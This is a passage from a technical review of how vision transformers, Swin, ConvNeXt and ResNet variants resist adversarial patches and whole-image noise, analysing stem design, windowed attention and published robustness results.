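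But the model predicts the label from the class token, which joins the other tokens only after the tenth block. The last two blocks use ordinary self-attention, without a gate. An attacked token that is still harmful at that point can take nearly all of the class token's attention. Joshi and colleagues did not examine which layers their attack exploited, so this is only a possible explanation for the low figures.

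The results also suggest that the three models are ConViTs. ConvViT-Small and ConvViT-Tiny were the only two models on which scattering the pixels did not help the attacker. ConvViT-Tiny was correct on 18.4% of images when the pixels were scattered but only 4.0% when they filled one block. A model this sensitive to a single block probably has disjoint tokens, although most models with disjoint tokens don't show this pattern. The results count against convolutional stems only if the three models are CvTs, in which case convolutions at the start of a transformer did not protect it here.

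### Swapping only the stem

The cleanest comparisons of stems use noise spread over the whole image. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained models with and without a convolutional stem. For models with 16-pixel cells, they used the four-layer design from Xiao and colleagues, but with layer normalisation and GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU. This stem added 8.1% to the computation in ViT-S, about as much as one transformer block.

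Every model was trained against ℓ∞ noise of up to 4/255 and tested on 5,000 images with the same kind of noise. Two further tests used noise the models had not seen in training, one with an ℓ2 limit of 2 and the other with an ℓ1 limit of 75, where ℓ1 is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. These two tests measure whether robustness carries over to unfamiliar attacks.

The convolutional stem helped a little against ℓ∞ noise. With the longest training, it raised robust accuracy from 44.0% to 48.1% on ViT-S and from 48.6% to 49.5% on ConvNeXt-T. The gains were much larger against ℓ2 noise. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, with the patchify stem first and the convolutional stem second. Each row adds to the training in the row above.

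| Training | ViT-S | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 epochs from random weights | 35.5 → 39.2 | 20.8 → 40.0 | 28.9 → 40.2 |
| Start from a normally trained model | 34.5 → 47.1 | 38.3 → 46.2 | 42.4 → 42.4 |
| Heavy data augmentation | 37.3 → 47.1 | 36.5 → 47.2 | 38.1 → 47.8 |
| 300 epochs | 37.5 → 50.4 | 36.6 → 49.2 | 38.0 → 48.4 |

Isotropic ConvNeXt cuts the image into 16×16 cells, as a ViT does, but processes them with convolutions instead of attention. The convolutional stem helped ConvNeXt more than it helped the ViT in two of the four rows and almost as much in a third, so the benefit can't depend on self-attention.

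The benefit depends on training. On ConvNeXt-T, the stem added 11 points at first, nothing once training started from a normally trained model, and about 10 points again with heavy augmentation. In the last three rows, the models with convolutional stems also had the advantage of 100 extra epochs of training on clean images. No trained versions of these models existed, so Singh and colleagues combined a new stem with published weights for the rest and used the extra epochs to train the result. Only the comparison in the first row is unaffected by this difference.

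The effect is smaller in larger models and can reverse under the ℓ1 limit. On ViT-B, the convolutional stem raised ℓ2 robustness from 52.1% to 54.4% but lowered ℓ1 robustness from 33.1% to 31.2%. On InternImage, a recent convolutional network with a convolutional stem, switching to a patchify stem left ℓ∞ robustness at 47.0% and lowered robustness by a little over one point under each of the other two limits.

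### Overlap is not the whole explanation

If overlapping views caused the benefit, a wider overlap should help as much or more. Singh and colleagues tried several stems on ConvNeXt-T, each producing one position every four pixels. The views in the table below are calculated with the same two rules as before, and the other columns give robust accuracy in per cent.

| Stem | View | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
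| 4×4, stride 4 (patchify) | 4×4 | 46.5 | 38.1 | 14.9 |
| 7×7, stride 4 | 7×7 | 46.6 | 38.4 | 17.6 |
| 7×7, stride 4, then 3×3, stride 1 | 15×15 | 43.6 | 37.9 | 15.7 |
| 7×7, stride 2, then 3×3, stride 2 | 11×11 | 47.6 | 38.8 | 18.7 |
| 5×5, stride 2, then 3×3, stride 2 | 9×9 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 21.2 |
| 3×3, stride 2, then 3×3, stride 2 | 7×7 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 27.7 |

The second and last stems have the same view and the same overlap between neighbours, but differ by more than nine points under the ℓ2 limit and ten under ℓ1. Of the overlapping stems, the one with the widest view does worst. Small windows in the first layer seem to matter more than overlap, perhaps because they make the network build its features in several steps.

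Training may also explain part of this. The overlapping stems in the table started from random weights, while the rest of the network had already been trained with the patchify stem. When Singh and colleagues first trained the last two designs properly on clean images, the difference between them became negligible. They did not report this check for the 7×7 stems, and they leave open why a convolutional stem helps so much against unfamiliar noise.

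An experiment on ViT-S gave a similar result. Two 7×7 convolutions, each with a stride of four, give tokens the same 31×31 views as four 3×3 convolutions, also spaced 16 pixels apart. The two stems were almost equal under the ℓ2 limit, but the four-layer stem was three points better under ℓ∞ and five points worse under ℓ1. A patch would reach the same tokens in both models, but the models differ under other attacks, so the geometry alone probably can't predict their robustness to patches either.

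### Why the stem studies seem to disagree

Other studies appear to support the opposite change. Croce and Hein found that giving an adversarially trained ResNet-50 a patchify stem raised its ℓ2 robustness from 16.7% to 35.4%. Wang and colleagues (2022), as summarised by Joshi and colleagues, made CNNs more robust to natural distribution shifts, which are differences between training images and later images that no attacker caused, by cutting the input into cells. Shao and colleagues reported in 2021 that adding convolutional blocks to ViTs improved accuracy but reduced robustness to adversarial noise.

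Part of the disagreement comes from comparing the patchify stem with different alternatives. In ResNet-50, it replaces a 7×7 convolution followed by max pooling, whereas Singh and colleagues compared it with a stack of 3×3 convolutions. A patchify stem can be better than ResNet's stem and worse than the 3×3 stack. The 7×7 window can't be the only problem with ResNet's stem, though, because on ConvNeXt-T the stems that began with a 7×7 convolution did about as well as the patchify stem under the ℓ2 limit. Max pooling and differences in the rest of the network may also contribute.

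Shao and colleagues' results may differ because of training. Singh and colleagues used adversarial training throughout, while Shao and colleagues compared published models, most of them trained normally and with different recipes. The convolutional blocks they describe were also part of complete hybrid architectures, not a stem added to an otherwise unchanged ViT.

Singh and colleagues also list RobArch-S, a model from a study of ResNet design choices by Peng and colleagues (2023). It has about as many parameters as ConvNeXt-T and reaches 39.9% under the ℓ2 limit, compared with 38.0% for ConvNeXt-T with a patchify stem and 48.4% with a convolutional stem. Changing the first layers can therefore matter as much as many other design choices together, at least for this kind of noise.

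### From whole-image noise to attack patches

Singh and colleagues did not test adversarial patches, and their attacks were limited to much smaller changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ1 limit of 75 lets an attack turn 25 black pixels white, and an ℓ2 limit of 2 lets it turn only one. A 16×16 patch can change 256 pixels, but those pixels have to be next to each other.

Croce and Hein provide a rare comparison of both kinds of attack on models with different stems. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 and a modified version with a patchify stem with 4×4 cells and depth-wise convolutions, using the same setup for both. The robust accuracies, in per cent of 1,000 images, were as follows:

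| Attack | ResNet-50 | Modified ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 36.7 | 44.0 |
| ℓ2, limit of 2 | 19.2 | 34.3 |
| ℓ1, limit of 75 | 3.9 | 11.2 |
| 100 pixels anywhere | 6.6 | 14.5 |
| 16×16 attack patch | 16.3 | 17.1 |
| Frame two pixels wide around the image | 24.3 | 20.8 |

The modified network was much more robust to all three kinds of noise and to scattered pixels, but under the patch attack it classified only eight more images correctly, which could easily be chance. Under the frame attack, which is also confined to a fixed region, it did worse. Gains against whole-image noise evidently don't always carry over to adversarial patches.

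The patch result is also a problem for the idea that models are vulnerable because an attacker can completely control some of their tokens. Away from the edges, a 16×16 attack patch covers the whole view of one to four positions after ResNet's first layers, but of 9 to 16 after the patchify stem. The attacker therefore completely controlled several times as many positions with the patchify stem, yet the attack was no more effective. Croce and Hein changed the stem and the depth-wise convolutions at the same time, so the convolutions may have offset some of the damage. Also, with cells of 4×4 pixels, an attack patch controls whole positions under either stem. A convolutional stem with 31×31 views would largely prevent this.

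## Windowed attention in Swin Transformers

Like Croce and Hein's modified ResNet, Swin starts from 4×4 cells, so an aligned 16×16 attack patch controls sixteen whole tokens from the first layer on. But in most of its layers, Swin's attention mixes tokens only within a local window, which limits how far the attack can spread in each of those layers.

### The attack patch in four stages

Liu and colleagues designed Swin with four stages of transformer blocks. Between stages, patch merging turns each 2×2 group of tokens into one by joining their four vectors of length C into a vector of length 4C, which a linear map reduces to 2C. The window stays at 7×7 tokens, so it covers twice as many pixels in each direction after every merge.

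The table follows a 16×16 attack patch, aligned with a 16-pixel grid, through the model at an input size of 224×224. The last column assumes that the patch lies inside one window.

| Stage | Blocks (Swin-T / Swin-B) | Window in pixels | Tokens behind the attack patch | Share of one window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 / 2 | 28×28 | 16 of 3,136 | 16 of 49 (33%) |
| 2 | 2 / 2 | 56×56 | 4 of 784 | 4 of 49 (8%) |
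| 3 | 6 / 18 | 112×112 | 1 of 196 | 1 of 49 (2%) |
| 4 | 2 / 2 | 224×224 | a quarter of 1 of 49 | a quarter of 1 of 49 (0.5%) |

These counts only show which tokens overlap the attack patch. From the first block on, attention mixes those tokens with their neighbours, so they contain some information from the photograph and their neighbours contain some from the attack.

The third stage contains half of Swin-T's blocks and three quarters of Swin-B's. Its grid of 14×14 tokens, 16 pixels apart, matches that of ViT-B/16. An aligned attack patch occupies one token on either grid. In the fourth stage, a single window covers the whole image, so attention is global.

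Swin's small cells give the attacker an advantage when the adversarial patch is not aligned with the token grid. A 16×16 patch misaligned in both directions completely fills nine of Swin's first-stage tokens but none of ViT-B/16's.

### A large share of a small window

In a ViT with 16-pixel tokens, an aligned attack patch supplies one token in 196 in every layer. In Swin's first stage it can supply a third of the tokens that its neighbours attend to. Using the earlier attention formula with all other scores at zero, the attacker's tokens take half of the weight in that window once each has a score of

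ln(33/16) ≈ 0.7

compared with 5.3 for the single token in a ViT. The required score rises to 2.4 in the second stage and 3.9 in the third. Local attention therefore makes it easier for the attacker to dominate the early averages, but those averages affect only a small part of the image.

The window borders move in every second block. With fixed borders, neighbouring tokens on either side of a border could not exchange information until a later stage, so Liu and colleagues shift the borders by ⌊7/2⌋ = 3 tokens, which is 12 pixels in the first stage. Windows at the edge of the image are then only three or four tokens across. To process them efficiently, the model wraps the grid and masks out pairs of tokens that are not neighbours in the image.

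A 16×16 attack patch therefore crosses a window border in at least one of the two arrangements at all but 4 of the 196 aligned positions in the image. Along each direction, the regular borders cut through six of the 14 aligned positions, and the shifted borders cut through six others. The two remaining positions in each direction give 2 × 2 = 4 positions where the attack patch stays inside a single window in both blocks of the first stage.

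Shifting the windows also spreads the attack. If an attack patch lies inside one regular window, away from the image edges, it can affect that window's 7×7 tokens in the first block. The shifted windows of the second block overlap this area from several sides, so the affected area grows to 14×14 tokens, or 56×56 pixels. Tracing the window borders through the later stages shows that an aligned attack patch can affect every token by the fifth block at most positions, and by the seventh at the edges. In a ViT, it can affect every token after the first block.

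Occupying a large share of a window doesn't always help the attacker. In the second block, an aligned attack patch in the bottom right corner completely fills one of the narrow 4×4 windows. The patch receives all of the attention in that window, but the window contains no tokens from the rest of the photograph for it to affect.

### Averaging instead of a class token

Swin averages the 49 tokens of its last stage and passes the result to a linear classifier, whereas a ViT uses a class token. Liu and colleagues found averaging as accurate as using a class token.

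A class token can put nearly all its attention on one attacked token, whereas Swin's final average gives every token a weight of 1/49. Because the classifier is linear, its scores are the average of the scores it would give to each token separately. If the correct class leads by 5 points at every token, an attacker who changes only one token must turn its lead into a deficit of more than 48×5 = 240 to change the answer. If the attack affects all 49 tokens equally, reducing each lead by slightly more than 5 is enough.

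The average therefore protects against damage that stays in one place. But the last two blocks attend over the whole image, so an attacked token that attracts attention there can still alter the other 48 before the model averages them.

### Swin under the aligned attack

Gu and colleagues trained several other architectures with the recipe they had used for DeiT and ResNet, and attacked one 16×16 cell at a time. They call Swin Transformers "as robust as CNNs", and they found every CNN they tested more robust than the ViT models. They show Swin's fooling rates only in a chart, without exact numbers.

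They conjecture two reasons. Attention in Swin is local, so an attacked cell can't draw attention from the whole image. The shifted windows also group the cell with different tokens in different layers, which should make it harder to find one pattern that works in every layer.

Their result for MLP-Mixer supports the idea that attention matters. Mixer cuts the image into disjoint cells like a ViT, but mixes them with weights that are fixed after training. Its base version had a fooling rate of 31.4%, close to the 30.6% of ResNet-50 and about half the 61.5% of DeiT-small, so disjoint 16-pixel cells are evidently not enough to make a network as vulnerable as DeiT. In the 2021 tests by Joshi and colleagues, Mixer also kept more accuracy under a one-block attack (26.9%) than ViT (13.6%) or DeiT (17.3%), though much less than ResNet-101 (49.5%).

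Gu and colleagues also tried smoothing Swin's attention by dividing the attention scores by a temperature, a defence that had helped DeiT and LeViT. They call the improvement "tiny" and attribute this to Swin's design. Smoothing should have little effect if attacks on Swin do not work by drawing attention to the patch.

The small windows could explain the same result in another way. In the earlier ViT example, one token with a score of 6 took 67% of the weight, and a temperature of 2 would reduce that to 9%. In a first-stage Swin window where all sixteen attacked tokens have a score of 6, they take 99.5% of the weight, and the same temperature only lowers their share to 91%. Completely uniform attention would still leave them with 33%. Smoothing may therefore fail in the early stages because the attacker controls so many of the tokens in a window. The argument is weaker for the third stage,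 where an aligned attack patch covers only one of a window's 49 tokens.

Swin's attention also has a component that the attacker can't change. Its formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = SoftMax(QKᵀ/√d + B)·V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and contents of the tokens in a window, d is the length of a query, and B is the learned bias for each pair of relative positions. An attack patch affects Q, K and V, but B is the same for every image. When Liu and colleagues trained a Swin-T without the term QKᵀ/√d, so that position alone set the attention weights, its clean accuracy fell only from 81.3% to 79.3%. A Swin can therefore classify well without attention that depends on the image. It is unknown how much the standard model relies on B, but a model that relied on it heavily would be harder to mislead through its attention weights. Training the position-only version again and attacking it would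 help to separate this effect from that of the windows.

### Swin under the gradient-selected block

A 2023 study by Joshi and colleagues compared one gradient-selected block with 256 scattered pixels. The figures below are Swin's robust accuracies in that comparison, in per cent.

| Model | No attack | One 16×16 block | 256 scattered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 82.9 | 69.1 | 48.4 |
| Swin-Base | 85.1 | 73.1 | 48.7 |
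| Swin-Large | 86.2 | 73.4 | 48.0 |
| ViT | 85.0 | 59.5 | 25.4 |

The block attack made the three Swin models misclassify 14 to 17% of the images they had previously classified correctly, and the ViT 30%. Joshi and colleagues call this a single-token attack and say they fix the token size at 16 for all models. On Swin, however, the block covers sixteen first-stage tokens, so the Swin models kept most of their accuracy against an attacker who controlled more than one token.

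Pretraining probably does not explain the gap. Liu and colleagues report that Swin-B reaches 83.5% when trained on ImageNet alone and 85.2% after pretraining on a larger dataset, so the Swin-Base in the table was most likely pretrained. The first Swin probably was not, since its clean accuracy matches the 83.0% that Swin-S reaches without such pretraining. It still lost less accuracy than the ViT, whose high clean accuracy suggests that it was pretrained.

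The results for scattered pixels make it less likely that windows are the main reason for Swin's lead. Scattered pixels can fall in all 64 first-stage windows, so windows should do little to confine the attack. Yet Swin-Base was 23 percentage points ahead of the ViT under scattered pixels and 14 points ahead under the block. At least part of its lead seems to be a general resistance to changes in a few pixels, which could come from training, patch merging or averaging in the readout.

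Swin's accuracy under this attack is weak evidence of how it would fare against a determined attacker. The attack left the ViT at 59.5% accuracy, whereas Lovisotto and colleagues reduced a ViT-B to 0.1% with one attack patch in a fixed corner. Neither they nor Croce and Hein report a Swin result. A better optimiser reduced DeiT-B's robust accuracy from 13.1% to zero, and could also remove much of Swin's 69 to 73%.

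Gu and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues both found Swin harder to fool than a plain ViT, but their results differ on how it compares with convolutional networks. Gu and colleagues found Swin about as hard to fool as convolutional networks, while Joshi and colleagues measured only 38.3% for ResNet-50, far below Swin and also below the ViT. The 2021–22 comparison by Gu and colleagues is better evidence about architecture because they trained their models the same way, while Joshi and colleagues used published weights.

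### Retraining with different shifts

To find out why Swin did well, Joshi and colleagues trained four Swin models that differ in how far the windows shift in every second transformer block. The standard model uses a shift of 3. The table gives each model's robust accuracy in per cent for different sizes of attacked block.

| Shift | No attack | 1×1 | 4×4 | 8×8 | 16×16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
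| 0 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 71.6 | 60.3 | 33.5 |
| 1 | 82.0 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 64.0 | 36.2 |
| 2 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 75.2 | 66.8 | 42.5 |
| 3 | 81.9 | 79.9 | 74.4 | 64.6 | 38.1 |

The paper does not give the number of attacked blocks for this table. It was probably five, as in the paper's main comparison of block sizes, because the standard shift leaves only 38.1% here, far below the 69% or more that the published Swin models kept against one block. If so, the attacker controlled up to 2.6% of the image in several separate places.

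Tokens in Swin do not overlap at any shift. Each first-stage token comes from its own 4×4-pixel cell, and a shift of 1 moves the window borders by one token, which is 4 pixels in the first stage, 8 in the second and 16 in the third. Joshi and colleagues instead describe the shift as the number of pixels by which neighbouring tokens overlap, and conclude that overlapping tokens make the model more robust. Their clean accuracies are consistent with the shift moving windows, because going from no shift to the standard one raised accuracy by 0.9 points, similar to the 1.1-point gain in Liu and colleagues' own test of shifted windows.

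The paper also credits patch merging with connecting the windows. But merging happens between stages, and nothing suggests that it differed among the four models. The experiment therefore can't show whether patch merging contributes to robustness, even though the abstract names it as the operation that does.

The table supports the narrower claim that the three models with shifted windows were more robust than the one without, at every block size. Robustness peaked at a shift of 2 in all four attack columns and fell at a shift of 3. Joshi and colleagues add that the step from 0 to 1 makes the largest difference. This holds for the three smaller block sizes, but with 16×16 blocks the step from 0 to 1 adds 2.7 points and the step from 1 to 2 adds 6.3.

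Part of the first step also comes from better accuracy on clean images, which rises by one point between shifts of 0 and 1 and then stays level. Dividing each robust accuracy by the clean accuracy gives the share of correct answers that remain correct under attack. By this measure, both steps add about 1.6 or 1.7 points for 4×4 blocks, and the second step is larger for single pixels. The first step remains slightly larger only for 8×8 blocks, at 3.6 points against 3.4.

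### Containment does not explain the order

The model without a shift contains the attack most strongly but was the least robust of the four, which suggests that containment within windows does not explain Swin's robustness. Its window borders never move, so an aligned 16×16 block can affect only one quarter of the image until the end of the third stage. With the standard shift, the same block can affect the whole image well before that.

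This counts against Gu and colleagues' first reason and in favour of their second, that regrouping the tokens makes the attacker's task harder. But regrouping alone doesn't predict the best shift. With no shift, a 16×16 block stays inside one first-stage window in both Transformer blocks at a third of the aligned positions. That share falls to 18%, 8% and 2% for shifts of 1, 2 and 3. By this measure a shift of 3 should have been the most robust, but it was 4.4 points behind a shift of 2.

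The difference may just be variation between training runs. Joshi and colleagues mention no repeated runs, so each row seems to come from one trained model. If they used their usual 10,000 test images, the choice of images would account for only about half a percentage point of uncertainty in each figure. It is unknown how much robust accuracy would change if they retrained the same design.

Testing a shift of 5 would partly check the order in the table. Moving the window borders five tokens one way produces the same arrangement as moving them two tokens the other way, except at the edges of the image, so a shift of 5 should be about as robust as a shift of 2. A large difference between the two would suggest that the order is mostly noise.

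Complete control of a first-stage token does not seem to be decisive in Swin. A 4×4 block is just large enough to fill one of these tokens, but the standard model's accuracy fell by only 5.5 points between 1×1 and 4×4, even though the attacker had sixteen times as many pixels. It fell by a further 9.8 points at 8×8 and another 26.5 at 16×16, with four times as many pixels at each step. Blocks of those sizes can fill a whole token in the second and third stages, which might explain the larger drops, but so might the growing number of pixels.

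### Larger attack patches

Swin's advantage disappears once the attack patch is much larger than a token. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) presented an attack that people can hardly see. It chooses a region that matters to the classifier and has enough texture to hide changes, then alters the brightness of the pixels there but not their colour. They tested it on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, using each model's own gradients and an 84×84 patch covering 14% of the image to try to make the model classify each image as "toaster".

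It succeeded on 99.6% of images for Swin-T and 99.4% for Swin-B, compared with 99.5% for ResNet-50 and 99.1% for VGG16, an older convolutional network. The visible attacks of Karmon and colleagues, run at the same size, reached 99.7% and 100% on the two Swin models. These rates are all too close to 100% to rank the architectures. An 84-pixel patch is also exactly as wide as three first-stage windows, so it completely covers at least four of the regular windows wherever it is placed.

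Smaller patches are more informative. In their supplement, Dutta and Zhang report success rates on Swin-B of 97.3% for patches covering 8% of the image, 90.7% at 4% and 72.2% at 2%. A 2% patch is about 32×32 pixels, which rarely covers a whole 28×28 window. An attacker can therefore fool Swin-B on most images without controlling a complete window, even when the attack must produce a chosen class and hide its changes. Dutta and Zhang don't report ResNet-50 results at these sizes, so it is unclear whether Swin-B resisted the smaller patches better or worse than a CNN.

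The attack's success rate also rose with more optimisation. With a 6% patch on Swin-B, it was 86.0% after 500 steps, 94.2% after 1,000 and 98.6% after 3,500.

Whether Swin-B resists attack better than ResNet-50 evidently depends on the task or the training. Under an attack that limits each pixel change to 16/255, Swin-B gave the target answer on 70.5% of ImageNet images, against 98.8% for the smaller Swin-T and 97.8% for ResNet-50. On a set of face photographs, however, the same attack succeeded more often on Swin-B (91.2%) than on ResNet-50 (67.1%).

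Dutta and Zhang also checked where Grad-CAM, a method that maps the regions supporting a prediction, had its highest value after the attack. This point lay outside the attack patch on 81.3% of images for Swin-B and 53.7% for ResNet-50, which has no attention and had the lowest figure. The Swin-B result is weak evidence that attacks on Swin don't need to attract attention, because a randomly chosen point would fall outside a patch of this size 86% of the time, and Grad-CAM does not measure attention weights directly.

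Shao found that universal patches also become more effective against Swin-B as they get larger. Local attention may help more when a model labels every pixel, since most pixels are far from the patch, than when it gives one label for the whole image, which damage in one corner can be enough to change. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) placed a 150×150 attack patch in the lower right corner and found that Swin's robustness fell between that of convolutional models and models with global attention. The paper links this to Swin's moderate receptive field, the area of the image that can influence one output.

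### Attacks designed for Swin

No published patch attack seems to target Swin's windows or its 4-pixel grid. Gu and colleagues aligned their attack patches with DeiT's cells, which also aligns them with the grids of Swin's first three stages. These patch positions include every possible offset, in whole tokens, from the first-stage window borders. But their fooling rates are averages over positions, and an attacker would look for the position where the model is most vulnerable.

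Such an attacker could search in steps of 4 pixels, which gives 53×53 = 2,809 positions for a 16×16 patch, and compare positions inside a window with positions that cross a window border. They could also adapt the loss that Lovisotto and colleagues aimed at the class token. Since Swin has no class token, the new loss would have to raise the attention scores that ordinary tokens give to the attacked token. This would be most useful in the last two blocks, where a single window covers the entire image.

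## ConvNeXt and the modernised convolutional network

Swin uses smaller cells than a plain ViT, limits attention to local windows, merges tokens and averages its final tokens. Any of these differences could explain why it is harder to fool. ConvNeXt also has the small cells, merging and final averaging, but uses convolutions instead of attention. Attacking a Swin and a ConvNeXt trained the same way should therefore show how much the attention itself matters.

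### From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-T

Liu and colleagues started from ResNet-50, made one change at a time and retrained the network after each. The table gives the accuracy on clean ImageNet images after each step. All rows except the first are averages over three training runs.

| Change | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with its original training | 76.1 |
| Training recipe close to those of DeiT and Swin | 78.8 |
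| 3, 3, 9 and 3 blocks per stage instead of 3, 4, 6 and 3 | 79.4 |
| 4×4 patchify stem | 79.5 |
| Depth-wise convolutions | 78.3 |
| Wider layers | 80.5 |
| Inverted bottleneck | 80.6 |
| Depth-wise convolution moved to the start of the block | 79.9 |
| 7×7 convolutions instead of 3×3 | 80.6 |
| GELU instead of ReLU | 80.6 |
| Fewer activations and normalisations | 81.4 |
| Layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation | 81.5 |
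| Separate layers for reducing the resolution | 82.0 |

A ResNet-50 block shortens the vectors before its 3×3 convolution and lengthens them again afterwards. ConvNeXt uses an inverted bottleneck, which lengthens the vectors in the middle of the block instead. In ConvNeXt-T's first stage, a 7×7 depth-wise convolution works on vectors of length 96, a linear map expands them to 384, and a second linear map returns them to 96. Layer normalisation rescales each position's vector using only that vector's mean and spread, whereas batch normalisation uses averages over many images.

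The new training recipe alone accounted for 2.7 of the 5.8 points, so comparing ConvNeXt with a ResNet trained on its original recipe partly compares the recipes. The patchify stem had almost no effect on clean accuracy.

### What ConvNeXt shares with Swin

ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T are nearly the same size, with 28.6 and 28.3 million parameters, and both use grids of 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7. Between stages, ConvNeXt applies a 2×2 convolution with a stride of two, which combines the same groups of four tokens as Swin's patch merging. An attack patch therefore covers the same number of tokens in both networks at every stage.

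The mixing inside a stage also covers the same area. For each channel c, ConvNeXt's depth-wise convolution computes

new xᵢ(c) = Σⱼ wⱼ₋ᵢ(c)·xⱼ(c)

over the 49 positions j in the 7×7 square around position i. In the first stage the attacker can control up to 16 of these 49 positions, as in a Swin window. But the weight w depends only on the channel and on where j lies relative to i. The attacker can change what a token contributes and has no way to change its weight, which in Swin depends partly on the tokens themselves. Both models also apply layer normalisation right after the stem, so extreme pixel values can't make one token's vector much longer than the others.

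ConvNeXt does little to confine the effect of an attack patch. Away from the image edges, an aligned patch affects 10×10 tokens after the first block, 16×16 after the second and 22×22, or 88×88 pixels, after the third. From any aligned position, it can affect the whole grid by the eighth of ConvNeXt-T's 18 blocks. Reaching the whole grid in Swin-T takes up to seven of 12 blocks.

ConvNeXt and Swin still differ in more than attention. ConvNeXt has more blocks, and its square filters slide from position to position, while Swin's windows have borders.

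The isotropic ConvNeXt has the same 16-pixel tokens as a plain ViT, so the two would make a good comparison. Their small versions have 22 million parameters each and reach 79.7% and 79.8% accuracy on clean images, respectively, but nobody seems to have published a patch attack on this pair.

### Adversarial training at each step

Croce and Hein tested many of the same changes in 2022 to find out which ones make adversarial training more effective. They first trained each variant normally, then gave it 16 epochs of adversarial training with ℓ∞ noise of up to 4/255, computed in a single gradient step. The table shows percentage accuracy on 1,000 images. The ℓ2 attacks had a limit of 2 and were not used in training.

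| Model | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7 | 28.1 | 16.7 |
| with GELU | 61.8 | 29.6 | 13.6 |
| with wider depth-wise convolutions | 63.0 | 28.5 | 19.6 |
| with patchify stem | 61.4 | 27.4 | 35.4 |
| with patchify stem and GELU | 64.4 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| with all three | 64.6 | 35.0 | 38.2 |
| all three, and Swin's stage ratio | 66.3 | 35.5 | 39.3 |
| then inverted bottleneck | 66.0 | 33.3 | 28.9 |
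| then fewer activations and normalisations | 64.6 | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| all of ConvNeXt-T except Layer Scale | 65.2 | 36.5 | 36.7 |
| finished ConvNeXt-T | 65.2 | 37.9 | 29.5 |

The patchify stem had little effect on clean accuracy or ℓ∞ robustness but more than doubled ℓ2 robustness. The architectural changes also interact. GELU alone raised ℓ∞ robustness by 1.5 points and the stem alone lowered it by 0.7, but together they raised it by 5.3.

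The later steps raised ℓ∞ robustness by only about three more points, but some of them raised or lowered ℓ2 robustness by much more. The inverted bottleneck lowered ℓ2 robustness by ten points, and the next change restored eight. Layer Scale, which multiplies each channel of a block's output by a learned factor that starts at one millionth, raised ℓ∞ robustness by 1.4 points but lowered ℓ2 robustness by 7.2. As a result, the finished ConvNeXt-T is less robust to ℓ2 noise than a ResNet-50 with only its stem changed.

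With 1,000 images, each of these figures has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and Croce and Hein mention no repeated training runs. The stem's 19-point effect on ℓ2 robustness is far too large for either to matter, but many of the smaller differences may be noise. No row isolates the effect of the 7×7 convolutions.

### The dimensionality conjecture

Croce and Hein conjecture that the patchify stem helps under ℓ2 because it acts as a kind of dimensionality reduction on disjoint groups of pixel values. For any vector x with d entries,

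‖x‖∞ ≤ ‖x‖₂ ≤ √d·‖x‖∞

so the two ways of measuring noise differ by a factor of at most √d. The smaller d is, the closer they come, and the more a model trained against ℓ∞ noise should also gain against ℓ2 noise. Over a whole image, √d is about 388. A 4×4 cell has 48 values, which gives 6.9. One position after ResNet's first layers depends on 11×11×3 = 363 values, which gives 19.

ConvNeXt-T's stem turns the 48 values of each cell into a vector of length 96, so it doesn't reduce the number of values in the usual sense. The conjecture can only be about how many pixel values determine one position, and later results count against that version. Singh and colleagues replaced ConvNeXt's patchify stem with two 3×3 convolutions, so that each position depended on 147 values instead of 48, and ℓ2 robustness usually increased.

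Even if the conjecture is right, it gives no reason to expect protection from adversarial patches. Changing all 768 values of a 16×16 patch from black to white produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of √768 ≈ 27.7, nearly 14 times the limit in these tests.

### Attack patches and frames

The ablation did not include patch attacks. Croce and Hein ran these only on the three normally trained models discussed earlier and on a few models with longer adversarial training, again against ℓ∞ noise of up to 4/255. They trained three of the latter themselves for 100 epochs: ConvNeXt-T, the ResNet-50 with all three changes from the table above (the "modified" one), and a ResNet-50 with GELU as its only change. The others came from earlier studies. The patch was 16×16 pixels, placed by the search over 365 positions, and the frame was a two-pixel border around the whole image. The table gives percentage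 accuracy on 1,000 images.

| Model | Trained by | No attack | Attack patch | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Croce and Hein | 70.7 | 21.9 | 18.7 |
| DeiT-S | earlier study | 66.4 | 21.4 | 25.8 |
| XCiT-S | earlier study | 72.8 | 18.7 | 21.6 |
| Modified ResNet-50 | Croce and Hein | 69.9 | 17.1 | 20.8 |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | Croce and Hein | 68.9 | 16.3 | 24.3 |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | earlier study | 68.2 | 14.5 | 19.7 |

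ConvNeXt-T has the highest robust accuracy under the patch attack, but it classifies only five more images correctly out of 1,000 than DeiT-S. DeiT-S had lower clean accuracy and kept a slightly larger share of it under attack, 32% against 31%. These results provide no evidence that attention makes adversarially trained models easier to fool with a patch, though DeiT-S and ConvNeXt-T were trained differently.

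ConvNeXt-T's lead over the modified ResNet-50 is 48 images, more than the choice of test images would normally produce. Both models have the 4×4 patchify stem, GELU and depth-wise convolutions, so those features can't explain the lead. It could come from the 7×7 convolutions, the inverted bottleneck, layer normalisation, Layer Scale and the other late changes, or from some difference in training. Single-step adversarial training had failed on both models through catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist only the exact attack it sees in training. Croce and Hein prevented this by computing the training noise in up to three steps for the modified ResNet-50 and up to two for ConvNeXt-T. The cause of the lead is unknown without patch results for each row of the ablation.

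The search also used only positions that favour the attacker on ConvNeXt. All 365 align with the model's 4-pixel cells, so every attack patch filled sixteen whole tokens. Whether ConvNeXt is harder to fool at the other offsets remains untested.

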